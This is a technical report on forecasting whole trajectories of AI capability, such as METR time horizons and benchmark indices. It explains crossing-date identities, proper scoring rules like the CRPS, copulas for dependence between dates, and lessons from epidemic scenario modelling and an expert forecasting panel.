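# Eliciting and scoring probabilistic forecasts of whole AI capability trajectories

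## What it means to forecast a curve

A trajectory forecast is a probability distribution over the whole future course of a measured quantity. A forecaster can state one as a formula, a computer model, or a set of a few hundred sample curves, each showing one way things might go. Weather services have long worked like this, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) lists the United Nations' population projections and the Bank of England's inflation projections among well-known probabilistic forecasts. For AI, the quantity is some measure of what models can do. The horizontal axis is usually calendar time, and sometimes the amount of computing power used in training.

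Most published forecasts of AI progress give only a slice of a trajectory forecast, such as the year a milestone will be reached or a test score for next December. Some slices that look quite different contain the same information.

### Three quantities that forecasters follow

The simplest measure of AI capability is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an answer key or an automatic checker, and the score is the percentage that a model gets right. The score cannot exceed 100%, and its floor is often 0%, or about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, because of guessing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that these limits obscure progress over long periods. Models of different ability can get the same score at the floor or at 100%, and because models improve quickly, they spend only a short time in between,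 where their scores differ.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, built a measure called the *time horizon*, whose definition sets no such ceiling. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% and sometimes 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result. It timed engineers on the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used a value supplied by an expert instead. It then ran each AI model on the tasks several times and recorded the successes and failures.

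A model mostly succeeds on the short tasks and mostly fails on the long ones. In its original method METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to those results, separately for each model:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes, p is the model's chance of success, and α and β are fitted parameters. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success (natural logarithm), which is zero when success and failure are equally likely, so log₂ t = α/β at the 50% horizon. With the invented values α = 3.5 and β = 0.5, log₂ t = 7 and the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. Since log 4 is about 1.39, log₂ t = (3.5 − 1.39)/0.5, or about 4.2, and the same model's 80% horizon is only about 19 minutes. With these numbers, a forecasting question that omits the success rate is ambiguous by a factor of almost seven.

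According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is a skilled newcomer, such as a new hire, who needs longer than a colleague who already knows the project. The even odds of success at the horizon are an average across tasks, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

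Time horizons can grow past the longest task in the set used to measure them. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a time horizon of about a working week for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the frontier doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

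Then there is the option of pooling many benchmarks into one number, which is what the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method, assume that one number C describes each model's capability, much as an Elo rating describes a chess player. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which fixes how quickly scores climb from floor to ceiling. With the usual logistic S-curve, and a benchmark whose floor is zero, the predicted score is

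score = 1 / (1 + exp( −a(C − D) ))

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores of around 200 models on 40 benchmarks in the study. Two models with no benchmark in common can be placed on the same scale if other models and benchmarks connect them. The index can therefore track progress for years after any one benchmark reaches its ceiling.

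The index has no natural unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, frontier models gained about 0.6 units a year, which can only be interpreted by comparison, as about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff. METR's measure has a meaning outside the statistics because it uses human working time, and Epoch gives that up in order to combine many benchmarks.

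### Percent, log-odds and doublings

Suppose a model's capability starts equal to a benchmark's difficulty and rises by one unit a year, with a slope of 1. Its scores are then 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain in score shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though capability rises steadily. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 96% for the third and 119% for the fourth. The log-odds of the same scores are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a straight line through the first two predicts the rest correctly. This is why forecasters who model benchmark scores often work in log-odds and convert back at the end. A forecast of 95% plus or minus ten points has the same problem as the straight line through the raw scores, since part of its range lies above 100%.

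Time horizons are best expressed in doublings, using a base-2 logarithm, so that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings, or roughly a tenfold increase, per year.

There's decent evidence that doublings don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve that all models share. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are all about equally hard for an AI, however long they take a person. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. They also see no reason why much longer tasks should follow the straight line. Even so, when they stretched their own model's ability scores to METR's scale, the result almost coincided with horizons from a version of METR's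 straight-line method. That method may be measuring a general ability on these tasks more than it measures human time.

So whether progress is accelerating depends partly on the scale. Results from the same models can curve upwards in hours, form a straight line in doublings and flatten out in percent. Probabilities don't change with the scale. A 30% chance that the horizon exceeds 32 hours is also a 30% chance that its base-2 logarithm exceeds 5, and medians and other quantiles convert in the same way. Averages don't, because the average of 16 and 64 hours is 40 hours, but the midpoint in doublings is 32. Forecasters who state quantiles can therefore change scale later without redoing the forecast.

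### The calendar, computing power and the record

A scaling curve plots capability against training computation. It shows the capability developers get from a given amount of computing power with the methods of the day, and it contains no dates. A trajectory over time also depends on how fast developers increase their computing power and how fast their methods improve.

Ho and colleagues tried to separate these by combining their capability estimates with data on how much computation each model took to train. They concluded that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which means the scaling curve continually shifts. If the largest training run also grew fourfold in a year (an invented figure), next year's largest model would be as capable as one trained with 24 times this year's computation using this year's methods. A forecaster who knew the current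 scaling curve perfectly could still be badly wrong about 2028 by misjudging either growth rate. The opposite mistake is to fit a curve to results over time and read it as the return on computing power.

A question like "what will the score be in December?" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the newest model, one company's next model, or the best result anyone has had so far. Only the last reading gives a record curve, M(t), which is the best result among all measured models released on or before date t. M(t) stays flat until a better model is released, then jumps, and it can never fall. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* draws this curve from METR's results as a running maximum over 26 models. The restriction to measured models matters in practice, because METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

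### One date or all of them

In January 2026, when the record 50% time horizon was about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted what the record would be at the end of that year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but Cotra moved the median up because recent progress might have been faster.

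These three numbers roughly describe a *marginal distribution*, the forecast for one date without regard to any other. It is the function F(x) = P( M(t) ≤ x ) for a fixed t. A *fan chart* plots the quantiles of such a forecast for each quarter and joins the medians, the 20th percentiles and so on, forming a band that normally widens into the future. The chart shows only a series of marginal distributions. The joining lines are visual aids, and the line along the top of the band need not be a path that any single future would follow.

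The *joint distribution* covers all the dates together. It gives probabilities such as P( M(t₁) ≤ x₁ and M(t₂) ≤ x₂ ), for any number of dates. If a forecast consists of a thousand sample curves, the marginal distribution for June is the thousand June heights, in any order, and likewise for December. The joint distribution also specifies which June height belongs with which December height. Discarding this pairing leaves the fan chart unchanged but loses the forecast's dependence between dates.

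### Levels at dates and dates at levels

A *crossing date* is the first date on which a trajectory reaches a given level. Write T(L) for the date on which the record first reaches level L. A milestone forecast ("when will the time horizon reach one working month?") is a distribution for a crossing date, and on its face it is a different kind of thing from a forecast of the level in December. For a record curve, though, the two are tied together exactly:

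P( T(L) ≤ t ) = P( M(t) ≥ L )

If the record reached L on or before date t, it is still at least L at t, because a record cannot fall. Conversely, if the record is at least L at t, it must have first reached L at or before t. The two events are therefore the same, so they have the same probability whatever model of progress the forecaster uses.

Cotra's forecast thus also gives probabilities for crossing dates, without any new assumption. A 20th percentile of 15 hours means an 80% chance of crossing 15 hours by the end of 2026. The median means a 50% chance of crossing 24 hours by then, and the 80th percentile means a 20% chance of crossing 40 hours. Each of these probabilities is one point on a different crossing-date distribution. Filling in any of the three distributions would require Cotra's marginal forecasts for other dates.

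The grid of probabilities below shows both readings together. Each cell gives a hypothetical forecaster's probability that the record 50% horizon will be at least a given length by a given date.

| By the end of | 80 hours | 160 hours | 320 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 70% | 35% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| June 2028 | 96% | 82% | 60% |

Each row gives the distribution of the level on one date, and each column gives the distribution of the date when the record crosses one level. In the middle column, the forecaster gives a 30% chance (65 minus 35) that the record passes 160 hours in the second half of 2027, and an 18% chance that this happens after June 2028 or never. Probabilities must fall from left to right and rise from top to bottom. If someone estimates milestone dates one day and levels the next, and the resulting grid breaks this rule, some of their estimates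 contradict each other.

The same method works on a fan chart, except that the top of the band gives the early dates and the bottom gives the late ones. A horizontal line at 320 hours, read from the left, meets the 90th-percentile line first, at the end of June 2027, so the forecaster sees a 10% chance of crossing 320 hours by then.

The identity holds only if the curve cannot fall. The score of each company's latest model can fall, so a trajectory may reach L in March and be back below it by June. The chance of having crossed L by June is then larger than the chance of being above L in June. The identity also requires a fixed measure, because changing the measure can lower a past record. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026 and remarked that the work had shown the importance of defining which tasks one wants to measure performance on (METR, 2026). The identity also works with training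 computation in place of time: if M is the best result anyone has achieved with at most a given amount of training computation, it links levels to the computation needed to reach them.

### Scoring a single forecast

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Lower scores are better in the rest of this report.

The Brier score is the oldest of the common rules for scoring forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that the record passes 160 hours by December. Reporting 0.7 gives a score of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises the expected score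 to 0.25. In general, someone who believes p and reports r expects a score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)², which is lowest only when r = p.

Squaring the distance between probability and outcome matters because the unsquared distance would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but 0.30 for reporting 1, and since lower scores are better, would have an incentive to claim certainty.

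A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Jordan and colleagues state the condition for forecasts of any kind. Let S(F, y) be the score of a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y, with lower scores being better. The rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution G, the expected value of S(G, Y) is no larger than that of S(F, Y) for every alternative F. It is strictly proper if only F = G achieves the minimum. The Brier score is strictly proper for yes-or-no events. Proper scores are meant for comparing forecasters on the same outcomes, and a score of 0.21 alone is little evidence of whether a forecast was good.

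Levels and dates are numbers on a scale, though, and two strictly proper rules dominate there. The *log score* is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y the outcome. Only the density at the outcome counts. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, compares the entire distribution with the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The integrand is therefore a Brier score for the question "will the outcome be at most z?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over every threshold.

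For a forecast given as m samples X₁ … Xₘ, Jordan and colleagues give an equivalent formula. The score is the average distance from the samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. If three samples for the record horizon are 16, 32 and 128 hours and the outcome is 64 hours, then in doublings (log₂ of hours) the samples are 4, 5 and 7 and the outcome is 6.

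- The distances to the outcome are 2, 1 and 1, with an average of 4/3.
- The distances between different samples are 1, 3 and 2. All nine ordered pairs together sum to 12, so half their average is 12/18, or 2/3.
- The CRPS is 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 of a doubling.

The integral gives the same answer. Between 4 and 5, the forecast puts probability 1/3 below the threshold and the true value is 0, so the squared error is 1/9. Between 5 and 6, the squared error is 4/9. Between 6 and 7, the forecast puts 2/3 below the threshold and the true value is 1, so the squared error is 1/9. The total is 6/9. The CRPS extends absolute error to distributions, so if all three samples had been 5, the pair term would be zero and the score would be 1, the ordinary absolute error.

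The log score penalises a confident mistake much more heavily than the CRPS does. If two bell-shaped forecasts have the same centre but standard deviations of one and two doublings, and the outcome lands four doublings from that centre, their log scores are 8.9 and 3.6, while their CRPS values are 3.4 and 2.9. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) lists this among several differences between the rules. The log score punishes overconfidence much more severely than underconfidence, and it can grow towards infinity when a forecast gave the outcome almost no density, while the CRPS grows only in line with the distance. The paper also gives a case where the log score seems too forgiving. Two people forecast the number of goals in a football match, and both put 35% on the number that occurs. Their log scores are equal even if one of them spread the remaining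 probability over much more distant results, but the CRPS penalises that person more.

The log score also requires a density, which a handful of sample curves does not supply, so someone has to smooth the samples first. Jordan and colleagues warn that for outcomes in the tails, the score may depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. The CRPS can be computed directly from the samples.

However, the CRPS depends on the scale. The example above scores 23.1 in hours, and the range from 64 to 128 hours contributes 31% of that score, compared with 17% when the score is computed in doublings. Bosse and colleagues found the same effect across forecasts: average CRPS values rise strongly with the size of the quantity, so the largest targets dominate any average. For a quantity that grows tenfold a year, a CRPS in hours would mostly reflect the forecast for the last date. The choice of scale matters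 less for log scores, because moving from hours to doublings changes every forecaster's log score by the same amount for a given outcome, leaving the differences between forecasters unchanged.

The CRPS is a sum of Brier scores, so it can be built up from the cells in the grid of levels and dates. Suppose the record passes 80 hours in spring 2027 and 160 hours that autumn, and has not reached 320 by June 2028. When each of the nine cells is scored with the Brier rule, the rows, one for each date, sum to 0.22, 0.26 and 0.39. The columns, one for each milestone, sum to 0.10, 0.28 and 0.49. Both sets add up to 0.87 because they contain the same nine scores. With a fine enough grid, the row sums become CRPS values for levels and the column sums become CRPS values for crossing dates, each cut off at the edges of the grid. The total over the same range of levels and dates is therefore the same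 whether forecasters state levels or milestone dates. It also makes no difference whether a forecaster expects a fast start to last or to fade, because the nine probabilities can be identical in both cases.

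## What forecasts for separate dates leave unsaid

A forecaster's view on whether a fast start will last is part of the forecast's *dependence structure*, which is the information in the joint distribution that the marginal distributions for separate dates don't contain.

### Two forecasters, one fan chart

Two forecasters predict AI capability one, two and three years from now, measured in doublings above today's level. Forecaster A expects steady growth but is unsure of the rate, and gives it a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 2 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 1. A's forecast for the level in year t therefore has mean 2t and standard deviation t. Forecaster B gives the same distribution for each year but treats the years as independent, so learning one year's level would not change B's forecasts for the others.

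Their fan charts are identical. They agree on every question about a single year, but not on questions that involve several.

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the level in year 3 at least 9? | 16% | 16% |
| Does the level fall between years 1 and 2? | 2% | 19% |
| Does it rise by more than 4 doublings between years 2 and 3? | 2% | 29% |
| Is it above the chart's 90th-percentile line in all three years? | 10% | 0.1% |
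| Is it at least 6 in at least one of the three years? | 50% | 58% |
| If year 1 comes in at 3, what is the expected level in year 3? | 9 | 6 |

A and B give different chances of a fall from year 1 to year 2. For A, the change is the growth rate, which is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it is negative about 2% of the time. For B, the change is the difference between two independent numbers. Its mean is also 2, but the variances add up to 1 + 4 = 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.24. Zero is then only 0.89 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance of a fall is 19%.

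If the year 1 value is 3, A concludes that the rate is 3 per year and expects 9 in year 3. B has learned nothing about year 3 and still expects 6. A joint forecast thus specifies in advance how its author will update on the curve itself, though other news, such as news about chip supply, could still change either forecaster's expectations. Neither forecaster is sensible, because A becomes certain of the whole future after one observation and B sees nothing odd in losing several doublings in a year. Most people's beliefs about AI progress are presumably somewhere in between, and a fan chart doesn't show where.

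Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) give an example with coins in *From Predictions to Decisions*. One person thinks a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads on each toss, independently of the others. Another thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give heads a probability of 2/3 on any single toss, but the first person gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

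### Ranks and the copula

The difference between A and B is easier to describe with ranks. The rank of a value is the forecast probability that that year's level will be at or below it. A level of 3 in year 1 has a rank of 84%, as do 6 in year 2 and 9 in year 3. In every future possible under A, the level has the same rank each year, while under B the ranks in different years are independent.

A *copula* is the joint distribution of the ranks. Each rank on its own is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the forecast looks like, so the copula contains nothing about the marginal distributions. It describes only how the ranks at different dates go together. The mathematician Abe Sklar showed in 1959 that every joint distribution F consists of its marginal distributions F₁, …, F_H and a copula C:

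F(x₁, …, x_H) = C( F₁(x₁), …, F_H(x_H) )

Converting each threshold to its rank and applying the copula to the ranks gives the probability that the level is at or below x₁ on one date, x₂ on the next and so on. Conversely, any copula combined with any set of marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution. B's copula multiplies the ranks, and A's takes the smallest. The probability that the level is at or below its median in all three years is therefore 0.5³ = 12.5% for B and 50% for A.

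Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) use the theorem in *Foundation Model Forecasts* to prove that the dependence between dates cannot be recovered from a fan chart. For two or more dates with continuous marginal distributions, infinitely many joint distributions share those marginals, and they give different probabilities for events that depend on the path.

Unlike ordinary correlation coefficients, the copula doesn't change when the scale changes, say from hours to doublings, because every rank stays the same. Two people who prefer different scales can therefore compare their views on dependence directly.

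The record on a record curve may not improve before a given date, so its marginal distribution for that date has a lump of probability at today's value. As *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks* (2013) explains, Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only if the marginal distributions are continuous. With a lump, several copulas can describe the same joint forecast, but this is harmless.

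### Turning a fan chart into paths

Someone who has only a fan chart and needs sample paths has to get a copula from another source. For each path, they use the copula to draw one rank per date, then take the level at that rank in the forecast for that date. Any copula preserves the marginal distributions, so the choice affects only how levels at different dates are paired.

The crudest option is to draw a new rank for each date, which produces B's forecast. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting paths as jagged and highly unrealistic, because a high value at one step normally makes a high value at the next more likely. The opposite extreme is to draw one rank and use it for all dates, which produces A's forecast. Each path then follows a single quantile line of the fan chart,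 so a path that starts behind another never overtakes it.

A first-order autoregressive completion lies between the two. It gives neighbouring dates similar ranks, and the similarity fades as the dates get further apart. Baron and colleagues draw a set of normal variables, one per date, in which dates i and j have correlation ρ^|i−j|. They then convert each variable to its rank and the rank to a level. They estimate ρ as the correlation between consecutive past observations in the series. With ρ = 0.9 and the marginal distributions that A and B share, the chance of a fall between years 1 and 2 is about 4.5%. If the level in year 1 is 3, the expected level in year 3 is 8.4, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Weather forecasters also use the Schaake shuffle, which copies the pattern of ranks from stretches of past observations.

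Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, tested how much the choice matters with real data. They took forecasts from three general-purpose forecasting models on 14 tasks, including weather, economic and COVID-19 series, kept every sample value at every date and changed only which values belonged to the same path. Compared with independent pairing, the autoregressive method improved the variogram score, which compares forecast and observed differences between pairs of dates, by about 20%. It improved the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several dates at once, by less than 3%. A fixed high ρ achieved much of the gain without any estimation from history. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, tried eight completions on two models' quantiles and also found the autoregressive one best, while a single shared rank did slightly worse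 than independence.

These results may not carry over to AI progress. Choi and colleagues warn that a completion based on history works only if past dependence persists. In tests by Yao and colleagues, such a completion did worst relative to a model that generates its own paths when only 64 past values were available. The series of AI records is even shorter. Poleg's record curve, for example, covers only 26 models.

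### What a record curve rules out

A record cannot fall, which rules out some copulas. Independent ranks produce some falling paths whenever the plausible ranges for two dates overlap. The autoregressive method usually does too, though its paths fall less often (4.5% of the time in the example). A shared rank never produces a falling path as long as no quantile line on the fan chart slopes downwards. Even A's forecast breaks this condition, because its 1st percentile falls from −0.33 in year 1 to −0.65 in year 2. No copula can fix that, so A would have to change the marginal distributions before anyone could use them for a record.

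Replacing each path with its running maximum removes the falls but changes the forecast. B's probability of being at 6 or more in year 3 would go up from 50% to 58%.

Knowing that the record can't fall still leaves a lot open. In the hypothetical grid of time horizons given earlier, the forecaster gives a 35% chance that the record passes 160 hours by June 2027, a 10% chance that it passes 320 hours by then, and a 35% chance that it passes 320 hours by December. These forecasts don't determine how likely the record is to pass 320 hours by December if it has passed 160 hours by June.

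The probability that a future passing 160 hours by June also passes 320 by December could be 100%, if exactly the same futures pass both thresholds. It could also be as low as 29%, if the only ones that pass 320 by December are those that have already done so by June (10 of the 35 percentage points). The other futures that pass 320 by December would then jump from below 160 hours in the second half of the year. Both answers fit every cell of the grid and are consistent with a record that never falls.

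### What epidemic modellers lost

Epidemiologists have faced this problem in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, groups that combined several models' output usually asked each team for a set of quantiles per week. In mid-2022 the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub switched to asking for simulated trajectories, up to 100 per model for each scenario and target. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats by reducing 5,920 trajectories to 23 quantiles a week. The trajectories came from five teams and covered cases or deaths in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain for up to a year.

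With the trajectories, they could count peaks, estimate when each would come and add up totals. In 10% of the trajectories, the total exceeded the previous year's. Weekly quantiles aren't enough to calculate that figure, because it depends on whether the bad weeks occur in the same trajectory.

In the study, the upper end of the 98% interval for Spain's combined forecast averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when the researchers pooled all trajectories, but only 173 when they took the median of the models' quantiles. This gap came from taking the median across models that disagreed, and had little to do with dependence between weeks. When the researchers instead rebuilt each model's distribution from its quantiles and pooled those distributions, the result was nearly identical to pooling the trajectories.

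Trajectories also let the researchers reuse old forecasts. As new data arrived, they gave more weight to the trajectories that had been closest so far, which is the same kind of updating that A does after year 1. The median score of the weighted forecasts was only 1% better than without weighting, and forecasts of deaths in Belgium got worse when the weights used between 14 and 26 weeks of data. The improvement reached 23% when the weights used all 31 weeks, but that left little or no new data for a fair test.

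A fan chart can also mislead people who know what each quantile means. In *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) imagine an island where epidemiologists know everything about a coming virus except when it will arrive. Their simulated epidemic curves differ only in when they start. On any given day most of the curves are not at their peak, so the daily percentiles suggest a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, even though every curve exceeds 4,000.

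The same thing happened with real models. In 500 simulations of Danish hospital admissions under a worst-case assumption about social distancing, 67% of the curves peaked above that day's 75th percentile, compared with 54% under moderate assumptions and 38% under optimistic ones. Juul and colleagues note that daily percentiles do describe the curves well if each curve stays at the same percentile throughout, which is the shared-rank case.

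One proposed alternative to summarizing each date separately is to rank whole curves. The method repeatedly draws a handful of curves at random, marks out the area they span, and gives a point to every curve that lies entirely inside it. The curves with the most points are the most central, and a *curve box plot* shows the area spanned by the most central half. For a specific danger, one can calculate the share of curves in which it occurs, such as those with at least 300 hospital admissions a day for 20 days running.

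Averaging forecasts separately for each date can hide how steeply a record curve will rise. Suppose forecasters are sure that one breakthrough next year will add three doublings overnight and that nothing else will change, but they think the breakthrough is equally likely to come on any day. Their average forecast rises by a quarter of a doubling each month, although in every future they consider possible the curve jumps on one day and is flat for the rest of the year. A government that reads the average as a path will plan for gradual progress.

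### Whether to ask for whole paths

Marginal distributions don't determine joint ones, but that justifies asking for whole trajectories only if the people who use the forecasts care about what is missing. This is less obvious for records than for epidemics. Perez-Diaz and colleagues list the time until a threshold is crossed among the questions that require paths. That is true of a machine's vibration, which goes up and down. A record moves in only one direction, so forecasts for separate dates already give the full distribution of every milestone date. They also give the average time between two milestones, provided both dates have finite averages. But they don't give the spread of that time, the chance of an unusually fast half-year, or what to expect after a surprise. Much of the argument about AI progress concerns these things, since people want to know whether a burst of progress will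 continue.

Forecasters must also know something about dependence that users couldn't fill in themselves, and this is probably the most important condition. If every forecaster's view amounted to "fairly persistent", a default value of ρ would be enough. Choi and colleagues found that a fixed value achieves much of the gain, which suggests that a default often is enough. But views about AI seem to differ in substance. Someone who thinks AI systems will speed up AI research expects fast progress in 2027 to lead to even faster progress in 2028. Someone who thinks developers are using up a limited supply of chips and electricity expects fast progress in 2027 to take some progress away from 2028. Both could draw the same fan chart, and the series of past records is too short to show which is right.

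Forecasters must also be able to state such views without too much work. A team with a simulation model has paths and only needs to save them. A person who forecasts by judgement doesn't have paths, and neither do some statistical methods that produce quantiles directly. Sherratt and colleagues add that quantiles take up little storage and may be more stable than a small sample of trajectories. For example, in a sample of 100 paths, a one-in-a-hundred event would appear in only one path on average.

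A decision that depends on only one date needs only the forecast for that date. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that a good forecast of the outcomes that affect the payoff is enough for a good decision, whatever the forecast implies about anything else. If A and B must each choose today how many computers to order for year 3 and can't revise the order, they should order the same number.

But few decisions are like this, because people can usually wait. Suppose a level of at least 9 in year 3 will cause a $20 million loss unless someone has bought a safeguard, which costs $2 million today or $6 million after the year 1 result. A should wait, because A will know after year 1 whether the level is heading for 9. The chance of having to pay $6 million is 16%, so the expected cost of waiting is about $1 million. B would learn nothing by waiting. Doing nothing has an expected cost of about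 $3.2 million, so B should buy the safeguard today for $2 million. A and B should act differently even though the loss depends only on year 3 and their forecasts for that year are identical.

Wen and colleagues also show that the relationship between outcomes at different dates can matter even to forecasters who only ever report one date at a time. Some forecasters keep a summary of past data and revise it with each new result, without going back to the original data. Their one-step forecasts can stay close to the best possible only if the summary retains nearly all the information in the data about the joint course of later outcomes.

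An easier alternative to having forecasters draw whole paths is to ask them for a new fan chart every few months. Each revision reveals some of the forecaster's beliefs about how outcomes on different dates depend on each other. But revisions also reflect other news, and they only show what the forecaster thinks in the one future that happens. They also come too late for anyone who has to plan for several futures today.

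Researchers also disagree about whether joint forecasts add much in practice. Wen and colleagues discuss a 2021 paper by Wang and others, which argued that joint log scores offer little new information because marginal scores almost entirely determine them in practice. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), by contrast, reports clear differences between machine-learning methods once they have to predict ten outcomes jointly. Both findings concern machine-learning benchmarks, and the dispute is partly about scores, because a score that hardly reacts to dependence will make joint forecasts look superfluous even when they aren't.

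### Why adding up scores for each date doesn't help

The usual way to score a forecast for several dates is to score each date separately and add up the results:

S(F, y) = S₁(F₁, y₁) + S₂(F₂, y₂) + … + S_H(F_H, y_H)

The right-hand side depends only on the marginal distributions F₁, …, F_H, so two forecasts with the same fan chart get the same total score for every possible outcome.

Suppose the levels turn out to be 3, 6 and 9. Each is one standard deviation above its mean, and the CRPS values are 0.60, 1.20 and 1.81, so A and B both score 3.61 in total. Now suppose the levels are 3, 2 and 9. The year 2 level is now one standard deviation below its mean, which gets the same CRPS as one above, so both totals are again 3.61. Yet A had ruled this path out, while B considered it as likely as the first. Adding dates, changing the weights or replacing the CRPS with log scores would still give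 A and B equal totals.

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that a sum of proper scores is proper, but a score computed separately for each date can't be strictly proper for the joint distribution, because every forecast with the right marginals gets the same, best possible expected score. A forecaster who believes in steady growth but finds independent draws easier to produce can submit draws with the same marginals without lowering their expected score. Even if an organiser asks for a thousand sample paths, an entrant can shuffle the values at each date across the paths without changing the score.

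Scoring each milestone date separately has the same flaw for a record curve, but a score for the time between two milestones does depend on how their dates are paired.

Pic and colleagues show that adding one strictly proper score for the joint distribution, with any positive weight, makes the whole sum strictly proper. Forecasters then get the best expected score only if they report dependence honestly, though the advantage may be too small to notice.

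Scoring revised forecasts also rewards forecasters for having the right beliefs about dependence between dates when the revision is due. If A and B can revise after a result of 3 in year 1, and the year 3 result is then 9, A's revised forecast for year 3 gets a perfect CRPS of 0 and B's unchanged one gets 1.81. However, the paths that A submitted at the start still don't affect the score.

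## Asking people for levels at set dates and dates at set levels

Most projects that collect forecasts from people ask about one date at a time. The organisers choose a few dates, ask each forecaster for some quantiles of the capability level at each one, fit a distribution to each person's quantiles and pool the distributions across the panel. They can also fix a level and ask when the record will reach it. If a forecaster is coherent, full answers in one form determine the answers in the other. But people's answers aren't always coherent, and every step between the answers and the published curve adds assumptions.

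### From three numbers to a panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has used this method since June 2025 in the roughly monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey.

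One question in the first wave was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Panelists forecast the highest score any AI model would reach by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. For each date they gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, by typing numbers or dragging points on a chart. The institute showed them the best score so far, 19%, and the rules for settling the question, including what would happen if the benchmark's problems changed.

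The institute discards answers whose quantiles are out of order. It also raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%, because a record can't fall. Such corrections affected less than 1% of forecasts. But Murphy and colleagues list no check across dates, so a panelist could apparently give a lower median for 2031 than for 2028 as long as both were at least 19%.

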